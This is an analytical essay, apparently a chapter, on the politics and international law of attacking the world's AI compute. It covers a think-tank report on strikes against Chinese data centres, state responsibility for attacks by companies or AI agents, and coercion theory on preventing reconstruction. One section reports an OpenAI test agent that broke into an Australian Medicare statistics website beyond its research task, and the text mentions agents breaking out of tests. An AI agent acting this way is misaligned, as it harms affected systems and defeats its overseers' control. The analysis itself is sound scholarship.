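The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, caused a small diplomatic quarrel in 2026 by discussing a strike on AI compute. *Superpowers and AGI*, which it published on 27 August, considers how competition between the United States and China might change if one or both built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks.

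CNAS gives American policymakers nine recommendations, none of which calls for a military strike. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. Officials would talk through an imagined crisis, as the players did in RAND's Robot Insurgency, and might well conclude that intervening would be a mistake. Others include setting up diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

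The main text discusses strikes more directly. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that sabotage and cyberattacks, which he considers first, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers missiles and bombs last and thinks they would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". According to a South China Morning Post article relayed by Chinese Press, a Chinese-language outlet in Canada, he also discusses preventive strikes before China has AGI.

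Many people probably learned about the report only from a headline. TechRadar reported in its headline that Stokes advised bombing Chinese data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an online incident monitor, described the strikes as a proposal and a recommendation. Both misstated Stokes's position, which was that the government should study such strikes as an option.

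The headlines were exaggerated but had some basis. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That goes further toward planning than a discussion exercise does. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that attacking Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He thought that striking them over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless.

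CNAS itself gives reasons to doubt that an American president would ever have a clear case for a strike. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's. It also warns that AGI might arrive gradually, or in a way that outsiders can't observe. In that case, a president who claimed a strike would have to persuade the world that China had been about to build AGI, probably by relying on secret intelligence.

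The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in an editorial that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons and that, because former officials often move between CNAS and the government, an extreme idea could later become policy. Chinese Press conceded that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

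This fits Critch's argument, since people in China reacted angrily to an intention that the American government had not expressed. But the anger did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing on their AI dialogue and incident channel later in September. An editorial also takes little effort to publish, and this one did not say what China would do if the United States attacked. Beijing would probably react much more strongly to a plan announced by the White House, or by a developer that might be able to carry it out.

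Global Times also warned that the digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but governments with few AI chips might share the worry. If a claimant destroyed the world's AI compute and went unpunished, somebody else might use the same argument to justify attacking those governments' power stations or telephone networks. These governments would have a reason to help punish the claimant even if they had lost little in the attack.

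## When a state answers for a company's attack

If a company claimed an attack on the world's AI compute, the victims would know who had carried it out. They would still have to decide whether the company's government had broken international law, because some forms of retaliation are lawful only against a state that is itself responsible. Lawyers also call this attribution, but they decide it by examining the attacker's ties to a government rather than by tracing the attack.

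The main rules are in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the General Assembly to clarify and develop international law, wrote its articles. The General Assembly took note of the articles but did not turn them into a treaty. Lawyers still regard almost all of them as customary law, which binds every state.

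Early doubts about whether international law applies to computer networks have largely disappeared, according to Macak (2016), though it is less clear how particular rules apply. The most detailed guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not binding, and the experts recorded many points on which they disagreed.

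### Whose acts count as the state's

A state breaks international law when an act counts as its own and violates one of its obligations. Destroying data centres in other countries would almost always violate those countries' rights, so the argument would mostly be about whose act it was.

A state is normally responsible only for the acts of its own officials and of others who act on its behalf, so the United States would not automatically be responsible for an attack by an American developer. The United Nations commentary on the articles explains that the law avoids making a state responsible for all its citizens and every company based on its territory, partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

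Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its ministries, armed forces, courts, police and local authorities. This covers officials of every rank. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when officials exceed their powers or disobey orders, as long as they are acting in an official capacity. In one old case, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, then took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. A government whose military hackers destroyed foreign data centres against orders could not avoid legal responsibility by saying they had acted without permission.

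Article 5 covers private organisations to which a state's law has given some public power. These may include a security company that guards prisoners or a railway company with its own police, though the state answers only for the railway company's policing, not its ticket sales. An AI developer normally has no public power, however important it is to the economy. It might gain some if a law authorised it to inspect data centres and switch off any that broke an AI treaty. The state would then be responsible if the company switched off the wrong ones.

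Most disputes about companies would concern Article 8, under which a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions, direction or control is each enough alone, but it has to relate to the wrongful act itself. Owning the company is not enough. When a state-owned oil company seized another firm's property, a tribunal did not treat the seizure as the state's act, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to cause it.

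A state is not normally responsible for the acts of rebels fighting against it, but under Article 10 it is responsible for what their movement did while seeking power if they become the new government. This could apply to a developer that used its AI to defeat the police and then took over the country. The company's attack on the world's chips might then count as the state's act, if a court accepted that the company had been a rebel movement when it carried out the attack.

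### How much control is enough

The articles don't specify how much control over a private group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, set a demanding test in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The Court accepted that the contras depended heavily on this support but did not attribute all their acts to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. The United States was still responsible for supporting the contras and for certain operations it had directed.

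The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted an easier test, called overall control, in the 1999 case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, because that determined which laws of war applied. A state has overall control of an armed group if it pays for and equips the group and also helps to plan and supervise its military operations. Nobody has to prove that the state ordered a particular crime.

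In 2007 the ICJ applied the effective control test to the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys in 1995, and decided that the killings were not Serbia's act. It rejected the overall control test partly because the war crimes tribunal that used it tried individuals and had no need to rule on state responsibility, and partly because the test would make states responsible for too much.

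Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, argues instead that the tribunal did have to settle the question, and that earlier cases and state practice support overall control as the test for organised groups. He was defending a ruling he had helped make as one of the Tadić judges.

The choice of test can affect whether a state is responsible. Suppose a government pays for a developer's data centres, attends the meetings where the company's staff plan an attack on foreign AI compute, and reviews their progress, but leaves the company to decide whether and when to attack. The government might well be responsible under the overall control test, but under the effective control test a victim would need evidence that the government had directed or controlled the attack itself.

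Relying on the easier test would be legally risky for a victim, because the Tallinn experts preferred the more demanding one, effective control, for cyber operations. The tribunal also had military groups in mind when it set out the easier test, so a company might not qualify. The demanding test protects governments from answering for contractors they cannot fully supervise. But a government that wanted an attack without the blame could support a company generously and not ask about the details.

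### When a government adopts a private act

A government can also become responsible afterwards. Under Article 11, a private act becomes the state's if the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own.

The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, when militants occupied the building and took the staff hostage. The ICJ did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act, because there was not enough evidence that the militants were acting for the state, but Iran had broken its separate duty to protect the embassy. About two weeks after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah, and other Iranian authorities endorsed and followed this policy. The Court held that their approval and the decision to prolong the occupation had turned it into an act of the state.

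The Commission distinguishes adoption from approval. A president who said after an attack that the world was safer without the chips would be approving of it, but probably not adopting it. If the president also announced that the government would use the company's AI to keep foreign data centres switched off, the situation would be much more like the Tehran hostages case. Seizing the system to stop the attack, or to keep it as evidence, would not be adoption.

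A government can accept responsibility even for something it tried to prevent and deeply regretted, provided that it makes its intention clear. Officials who wanted to calm foreign victims would therefore have to word their apologies carefully. They could say "we are sorry that this happened" without accepting responsibility, but saying "we take responsibility for this attack" might make the state answerable for it.

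Adoption can also settle a case where the victim cannot prove who gave the orders. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires and took him to Israel. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them volunteers and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved. The Commission thinks the captors may have been acting on Israel's instructions, and that a state's later adoption of an act can resolve such doubts.

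### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, and the International Court of Justice never found out who had. The court's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast closely and must have known about the minelaying.

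The Court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States" (IILJ, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016). Albania should have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching warships, but it did neither. Lawyers call the effort this duty requires "due diligence".

A state that breaks this duty is responsible for its own failure, not for the attack itself. Albania was responsible for keeping silent about the mines, and a company's home government would be responsible for failing to stop or report what the company was doing. This distinction affects how much the state owes. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay about £844,000 because a warning would have let the ships avoid the mines. In the Srebrenica case, it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide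 but awarded no money for this, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have prevented the killings. A government that learned of a company's attack an hour before it began might similarly owe far less than the cost of the lost chips.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that if a state knows, or ought to know, that somebody is using its territory for a cyber operation that seriously harms another state, it must do whatever is feasible to end the operation. They did not think it had to monitor networks for such operations or guard against merely possible ones. By that standard, a government that knew AI agents sometimes broke out of their tests, but had no warning of a particular attack, would probably not be at fault. A victim could argue that AI laboratories should be treated like dangerous industrial plants, whose risks states have to assess in advance. No international court has ruled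 on that comparison.

The home state's duties continue after the attack. In August 1923 unknown gunmen in Greece murdered Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was leading an international commission on the Albanian border. The League of Nations asked a group of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They answered that it is responsible only if it has neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime, or to pursue, arrest and try the criminals. Italy had already bombarded and occupied the island of Corfu within days of the murder.

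### Proof

International courts have no single standard of proof. According to the United Nations commentary, a tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States required "reasonable certainty" about who had acted and their connection to the state. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence because the accusation was so grave. Judges would probably require something close to that if one state accused another of destroying the world's AI compute.

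Victims can use circumstantial evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, so the ICJ let it rely on inferences from several facts pointing the same way, if those inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Victims of an attack by an American or Chinese developer would be in a similar position, since the company's records and staff would mostly be in its home country.

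A government that uses force on weaker evidence may have to defend its decision years later. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker sailing under the American flag near Kuwait, and in April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Gulf. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms within days of each incident. The ICJ ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either one. It described the evidence about the mine as highly suggestive but not conclusive. American intelligence agencies might well have expressed high confidence based on the same evidence.

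The Court's ruling could not undo the damage to the platforms. Governments also have no clear legal duty to publish their evidence before they act. After an unclaimed attack on AI compute, the legal standard would therefore restrain only governments that cared how a court might later judge them.

### Countermeasures

A government does not need a court's permission to respond. It can take unfriendly but legal steps, such as expelling diplomats or refusing visas, even without proof. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade treaty or disrupting a government's computers, but is lawful because it responds to another state's breach.

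Under the 2001 articles, the victim may take countermeasures only against the responsible state. It must first call on that state to meet its obligations, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be in proportion to the injury and must not involve force. Their purpose is to make the responsible state stop and repair the harm, so the victim must end them once that state has done both.

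These conditions suit a long-running dispute better than a single attack that is already over. The victim could still demand compensation or information about how the attack worked, but it could not lawfully use countermeasures simply to punish.

If the victim suspends a treaty with a state that turns out to be innocent, the victim has itself broken the law and owes compensation. A government that was 75 per cent sure of the culprit would have a one in four chance of making this mistake. That is a strong legal reason to begin with measures that are lawful whoever was responsible.

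No state can take countermeasures against a company. If a developer had acted alone, foreign victims would have to rely on criminal charges, extradition requests and private lawsuits. Victim states could take countermeasures against the developer's home government if it had failed in its own duty, for example by refusing to stop an ongoing attack, but only in proportion to that failure.

The plea of necessity is the one exception that does not depend on finding a culprit. It allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. The Tallinn experts accept that a state can use this plea when it does not know who is attacking it. A government might, for instance, cut off network traffic from a foreign data centre that was still spreading harmful software,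 but the plea would not cover bombing the data centre.

### Force against an attacker who is not a state

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Blowing up data centres across a country would very probably qualify. Disabling them without physical damage is much less certain to qualify. The Tallinn experts agreed that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are grave enough, but they disagreed about one that causes severe economic harm without injury or destruction. Their closest example to a global loss of AI services is probably an operation that crashes a major stock exchange.

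The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack but does not specify who must carry out the attack. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. But after al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001, the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence in general terms, and many governments had supported American military action in Afghanistan.

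Governments disagree even more about whether a victim may use force inside a state that did not carry out the attack. The United States, Australia, Canada and Turkey justified strikes on Islamic State in Syria partly by arguing that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Most of the Tallinn experts accept this reasoning for cyber operations too. Mexico and Brazil, among others, object because they fear that powerful countries will decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed to police its territory and then attack it.

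A developer's home government could rebut an "unwilling or unable" argument by acting quickly. If it arrested those responsible and shut down their system, nobody could plausibly call it unwilling, and a foreign strike would no longer be necessary. If the company used its AI to keep the police away, the government might be willing but unable, and the legal case for outside force would be stronger. The government might then invite foreign help, which would make the intervention lawful without relying on the disputed doctrine.

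Even those who accept the doctrine mostly think that the right to self-defence ends when the danger does. A strike on a company whose attack was finished would look like a reprisal (armed punishment), which most lawyers consider illegal. The victim's case for using force could therefore depend heavily on what the claimant said. A credible promise not to attack again would weaken it, while a threat to attack any new data centres would strengthen it. The dispute over preventive strikes is partly about how near a future attack must be to justify force.

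### A company acting alone

Suppose a developer destroys the world's AI compute without telling its government and stays silent. Its home state has not committed the attack. If the state knew nothing, it has probably not breached its duty to prevent the attack either. Victims can change the state's obligations by sending it their evidence. Once it knows that the attack came from its territory, it must do what it reasonably can to investigate and to stop any part that is still going on. If it ignored the evidence, it would breach these obligations, but the attack would still not be its own act.

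If the company claims the attack, its home government knows immediately and cannot use ignorance as an excuse for delay. Foreign victims no longer have to prove that the company did it, but to hold the state responsible for the attack, they still have to prove that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

A chief executive's statement that the company acted alone, or that the president secretly approved the attack, is evidence of whether the state is responsible, but it does not bind the state. Only people who speak for the state can adopt the attack as the state's own.

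### A company working for a government

Many AI developers sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies, so victims would quickly find contracts between a suspected developer and its government. A contract to supply AI software links the two, but it doesn't show that the government ordered an attack. Similarly, a government isn't responsible for how a company's drivers behave just because it buys lorries from that company.

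A contract to operate against foreign computers would be far more incriminating. Suppose an agency hires a developer to spy on one foreign data centre, and the developer then disables every data centre it can reach. The Commission would ask whether the destruction was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A government that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not generally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. But if the government had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions.

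As long as nobody claims the attack, victims may never see the contract. A claim would make the contract much easier to demand, because victims would know which company's files to ask for. The government could refuse on grounds of national security, but refusing would look bad even if the contract contained nothing incriminating. The judges in the Nord Stream trial already face a similar problem, because the defendant says Ukrainian secrecy rules limit what he can tell them.

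### A coalition of states

When several states carry out an attack together, each is responsible for it, and a victim can hold any of them to account. But coalition members may have played very different parts. One might have sent the aircraft or the hackers, another supplied intelligence, and a third signed a statement of support.

According to the United Nations commentary on Articles 16 and 17, a state that knowingly helps another state break the law is responsible for its help. If it directs and controls the other state in breaking the law, it is responsible for the act itself. A state that only voices support is not responsible unless its words amount to adopting the act as its own.

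If the coalition stayed silent, victims would have to trace each member's part separately, and they might never identify a member that had only shared satellite images. A joint claim would spare them much of this work. It might also increase the responsibility of minor members, because a government that declares "we carried out this attack" could be adopting the whole attack as its own. A cautious member would insist on a statement that described only its own role. If the coalition had set up an international organisation with its own legal identity to carry out the attack, a separate and less settled body of rules would also apply.

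### An AI agent acting without orders

The Commission wrote its articles about people, companies and public bodies. An AI agent is none of these, and no state treats one as a legal person, so lawyers would have to work out who was using it and on whose behalf.

If a government body was running the agent, the state is fairly clearly responsible for the attack. Armed forces act through their equipment as well as their soldiers, and a state that answers for officers who disobey orders would find it hard to argue that it does not answer for software that departs from its instructions. A lack of intent would not usually change this, because state responsibility does not generally require intent. But intent can matter for particular obligations, and governments have sometimes treated accidental strikes more leniently than deliberate ones.

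If a company ran the agent, the attack is private, and the home government is in the same position as after any other attack by a company. An agent that went far beyond a lawful government task would raise the same question as a human contractor who did so.

Even the company might not know its system was involved in an unclaimed attack of this kind, as OpenAI did not for several days after the Hugging Face breach. If the company later came forward, its admission would establish little beyond whose system it was. If the agent posted a message claiming the attack, the message might help investigators, but it would not be a legal admission by the company or the state.

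### The Medicare breach

Australia faced a small case like this in 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

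OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and directed his complaints at OpenAI, not the US government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He objected to the months of delay and, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, to how OpenAI had finally notified the government.

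The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. The taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to involve the police. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. The breach has since strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

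OpenAI admitted the breach and said its models "took actions we did not intend". It explained the delay by saying it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts, and offered to brief Australian security staff and provide evidence. It did not concede that it had committed an offence. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident utterly unacceptable but its impact relatively minor.

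Under the 2001 articles, Australia would have had little basis for a claim against the United States. The agent was working on an internal OpenAI test, not a task for the American government. The government could hardly have stopped the June breach, which OpenAI seems to have found only in a later review. Australia and the United States are also close allies, and the damage was slight. A rival that had lost its data centres to an American agent might be less willing to distinguish the company from its government, although the law would be the same.

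It may be difficult to hold even the company to account. Laws against hacking usually punish people who intend to get into a computer without permission, and the only instruction anyone is known to have given this agent was to research medical spending. Australia could be unable to convict anyone for an admitted breach. The taskforce is also examining whether existing law is adequate now that AI systems can do such things.

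## Why preventing reconstruction seems to require a claim

After an attack on the world's AI compute, people would still know how to make chips and still want them, so companies and governments would soon start to rebuild. An attacker who wanted more than a delay would have to keep destroying new data centres or frighten people out of building them.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, calls these two approaches brute force and coercion. Brute force, or denial, needs no cooperation from the victim. Coercion depends on the victim's choice, so the victim has to know what the attacker wants and believe that giving in will spare it further harm. Schelling compares two purposes of prison, noting that having many criminals behind bars is a success if the aim is to keep them off the streets, but a failure if the aim is to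 deter crime. Likewise, an attacker relying on denial would measure success by the number of new data centres it had destroyed, while one relying on threats would hope not to have to destroy any more.

### Compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the book, Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make an opponent do something. A driver can deter others from passing by parking across a road and sitting still, but someone who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it, fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent a crash.

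A compellent threat needs a clear demand. "Go back" is less clear than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far. The threat also needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply, because without one the opponent can keep delaying. It has to be believable, which often means starting the punishment and continuing it until the opponent gives in. Finally, the opponent needs assurance that giving in will not lead to further demands, such as a second mile of retreat after the first.

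An order not to rebuild would partly resemble compellence, although it sounds more like deterrence because it forbids action. Companies would already have chip orders and half-finished buildings on the day of the attack, and they would have to cancel the orders and stop construction. Owners of surviving machines might have to switch them off. Schelling notes that making an opponent stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence.

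Nobody could finish complying with an order not to rebuild, either. Schelling thinks that when an opponent has to refrain from something indefinitely, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to repeat the threat. An attacker that destroyed the chips its own AI system ran on might have none of these.

### What an anonymous attack leaves unsaid

If nobody claimed the attack, a government whose data centres had stopped working would not know what the attacker wanted. Rebuilding a small data centre for hospitals might be safe if the attacker aimed to prevent dangerous AI, but not if the attacker was preparing for war. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose can set a precise limit on unmonitored chips, but nobody could work out such a limit from the damage.

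An anonymous attacker could publish a limit and a deadline. Giving an assurance would be much harder, because victims would not know who was making the promise, whether the attacker had kept earlier promises, or whether someone else could order another strike.

Ransomware victims face a similar problem. The political scientist Reid Pauly discusses the WannaCry attack of May 2017 in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a 2025 book on coercion. Hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 to $600 for each machine. Victims had no reason to believe that paying would unlock their files, and after a week only about 300 had paid, though backups probably kept the number down too. Pauly notes that victims are more likely to pay when the ransom is small or when they urgently need the data, as hospitals do, so an anonymous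 demand can sometimes work without much assurance. But giving up AI indefinitely would be a far larger concession than a small ransom.

### Rebuilding as a gamble

An example with invented values shows how much assurance matters. Suppose a government values new AI compute at 100 and would spend 20 to rebuild it. If it rebuilds and nobody interferes, it gains 80. If it rebuilds and the attacker strikes again, it loses the 20 it spent and another 60 from damage to its economy, for a total of −80. If it complies and doesn't rebuild, it stays at zero, unless the attacker strikes anyway, in which case it loses 60.

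Let *s* be the chance of a strike after rebuilding and *r* the chance of a strike after complying. The government can expect 80(1 − *s*) − 80*s* from rebuilding, or 80 − 160*s*. It can expect −60*r* from complying. Rebuilding therefore pays when

80 − 160*s* > −60*r*.

If the government is sure that compliance will keep it safe, *r* is zero, and it stops rebuilding once it puts the chance of a strike above 50 per cent. If strikes seem unrelated to compliance, *s* equals *r*, and it stops only above 80 per cent. The loss of 60 is then equally likely whatever the government does, so only the risk of losing the new chips counts against rebuilding.

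A harsher threat is useless unless the victim can avoid it by complying, as the results for three sizes of further loss show.

| Further loss from a strike | Chance of a strike needed to stop rebuilding if compliance is safe | Chance needed if strikes ignore compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60 | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 27% | 80% |

An anonymous attacker would be closer to the right-hand column. Even if it made its attacks three times as destructive, it would not persuade anyone to comply, so it would have to rely on destroying nearly everything that people rebuilt.

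The result also depends on how much the government wants AI. If it valued new compute at 1,000 instead of 100, it would have to be more than 92 per cent confident in even a perfectly conditional threat before it gave up rebuilding. A government that expected advanced AI to decide who dominates the world might value compute that highly, and a claim of responsibility would do little to dissuade it.

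Real leaders would not know these values, and the example leaves out their pride. Suppose a government counts the humiliation of giving in publicly as a loss of 40. Even with *r* at zero, it would comply only if it thought the threat was more than 75 per cent likely to be carried out. A claim can therefore make a demand clearer but also harder to comply with.

### Why claimed threats often fail

A threat can fail even when its target knows who is making it. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book, Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. He blames many of the failures on what he calls the assurance dilemma: the steps a coercer takes to make a threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. Someone who had just destroyed every AI chip in the world would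 have an extreme form of this problem. People would have little doubt about the threat, but they would have trouble believing that one concession would satisfy the attacker.

Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may attach several demands to the same punishment, so meeting only one does not prevent it. A different coercer may strike anyway. Or the target's concessions may reveal secrets that lead to new demands.

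In the 1990s, Iraq's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions on their country. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003. American and British officials had shared some of what they already knew about it, so Muammar Qaddafi had less reason to fear that confessing would count against him. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him, which gave later targets reason to distrust such bargains.

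All three problems could arise after a claimed attack on AI compute. If a coalition claimed it, one member might want only to ban the largest training runs while another wanted to cripple a rival's economy. If a company claimed it, its promise not to strike again would not bind a government that seized its system. And a state might fear that inspectors would find a secret military project, which would give the claimant a reason to attack.

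Some states might fight rather than comply. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to make it stop expanding in Asia. When Japan offered concessions, American negotiators added further demands. Pauly argues that Japanese leaders concluded the embargo would never end and that their country would slowly weaken, so they chose a war they were likely to lose. A government that expected its rivals to cheat could see a permanent ban on AI in a similar way.

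### Destroying whatever people rebuild

An attacker that could not persuade people to stop rebuilding might keep sabotaging new data centres anonymously. If it destroyed nearly all of them, rebuilding would be unprofitable, even if nobody knew who was responsible or why. In the example, this happens when owners put the chance of losing a new data centre above 80 per cent.

Owners might also work out the rule from the pattern of failures. If every large data centre failed within weeks of opening and no small one ever did, companies would soon build only small ones, and the attacker would have communicated a demand without making a statement. But this works only if people recognise the failures as sabotage. Stuxnet's makers wanted the damage to Iran's centrifuges to look like ordinary faults, and engineers who believe they have a fault try to repair it.

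Repeated sabotage also makes it harder to stay anonymous. If each act carries an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure reaches 52 per cent by the seventh act. The true chance could rise faster, because investigators would be waiting for the next attack. A long covert campaign would probably become an open secret, and the attacker would then face retaliation without having given anyone an assurance.

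Denial requires more of the attacker than a successful threat does, because it has to continue for as long as people keep trying to rebuild. It also gives governments time to protect their new sites and search for the attacker. But denial doesn't depend on the victims trusting the attacker, so an attacker who believed that nobody would ever trust it might prefer denial.

### Making the demand in private

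Schelling himself saw a case for keeping some demands private. Complying with a compellent threat is usually conspicuous, whereas a country that has been deterred can say it never intended to attack. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, critics complained that President Lyndon Johnson had not said exactly what he wanted. Schelling suggested that North Vietnam might have found a vague or private demand easier to meet, because journalists could not have recognised when it gave in.

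A government that received a private demand not to rebuild could comply and say publicly that AI was too dangerous or electricity too expensive. Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS suggests that the United States might explain a slowdown by citing its own safety concerns. In the example, such an explanation would spare the government the 40 in humiliation, so the likelihood of a strike needed to make it comply would fall from 75 back to 50 per cent.

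During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Pauly thinks the pledge mattered more than the secret trade, because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to believe that withdrawing its missiles would end the danger. Both sides also knew whom they were dealing with, and the lack of that knowledge would be the main difficulty for an anonymous attacker trying to make a similar promise.

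Private demands could work if only two or three governments were able to rebuild. After a global attack, however, dozens of companies and many countries might try, and each would need to know the limit on rebuilding. Investors who were unaware of it would keep funding new data centres. The attacker could reveal itself to a few governments and let them announce the limit as their own policy, but those governments would then be enforcing a rule while hiding its origin from their citizens.

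### An automatic system that destroys new chips

Readers have sometimes taken Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs to mean a system that stays in place and destroys any new chips people make. Such a system would need neither a claim nor the victims' consent. If it reliably destroyed every forbidden chip and nothing else, *s* would be close to one and *r* close to zero, and people could learn the rule by seeing what it destroyed.

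The system would have to recognise forbidden chips correctly for decades. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though far more slowly, and engineers would look for designs that the rule did not cover, so a ban that defined AI chips narrowly would gradually lose its effect. A broader definition might lead the system to destroy computers that hospitals and banks needed, and people who had obeyed the rule would conclude that obedience did not protect them.

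People would still want to know who had built the system. If the builder were anonymous, a government would have no one to ask for an exception or tell about a mistake. It would also have to consider that the builder might change the rule and use the system against power stations or weapons. If the system needed advanced chips of its own, other powers would have good reason to search for them. The system could stop reconstruction without a claim, but others would probably try constantly to find and destroy it.

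### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

The United States and Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 and fought a second campaign against Iran from February 2026. Between the two campaigns, all sides argued about what Iran could rebuild. The analogy to attacks on AI computing is imperfect, because the strikes hit one country's secretive programme and everyone knew who had carried them out.

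Iran already had a reason to distrust American assurances. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Pauly thinks this deal was possible partly because the Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018. According to Manara Magazine (2026), this made any later American assurance worthless, since Iran's leaders had seen that compliance did not protect them from renewed pressure.

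Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, and Donald Trump announced the strikes himself. A ceasefire began two days later. *What Comes After the US-Israel Strikes on the Islamic Republic?* (Rezaeedaryakenari, 2025) describes the attacks as an attempt to make Iran reconsider both its nuclear ambitions and its role in the region. A country can show inspectors that it has stopped enriching uranium, but it is much less clear how it could prove a change in its regional role.

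In July, Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Iran was rebuilding. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo that inspectors could return. But Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect later that month, and by November Iran had abandoned the Cairo agreement. From Iran's point of view, one group of countries had punished it just after it made a concession to an international agency, which is close to Pauly's second problem. The European governments could answer that the concession was too small and too late.

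In December Rezaeedaryakenari still found it unclear how effective the June strikes had been. They had damaged some infrastructure, but analysts believed that much of the nuclear programme was underground or dispersed. By January Trump was using the threat of force to back three different demands. At the end of December he had threatened to attack again if Iran rebuilt its nuclear programme, and said he would also support an attack over its missiles. In January he threatened to intervene if Iran killed protesters.

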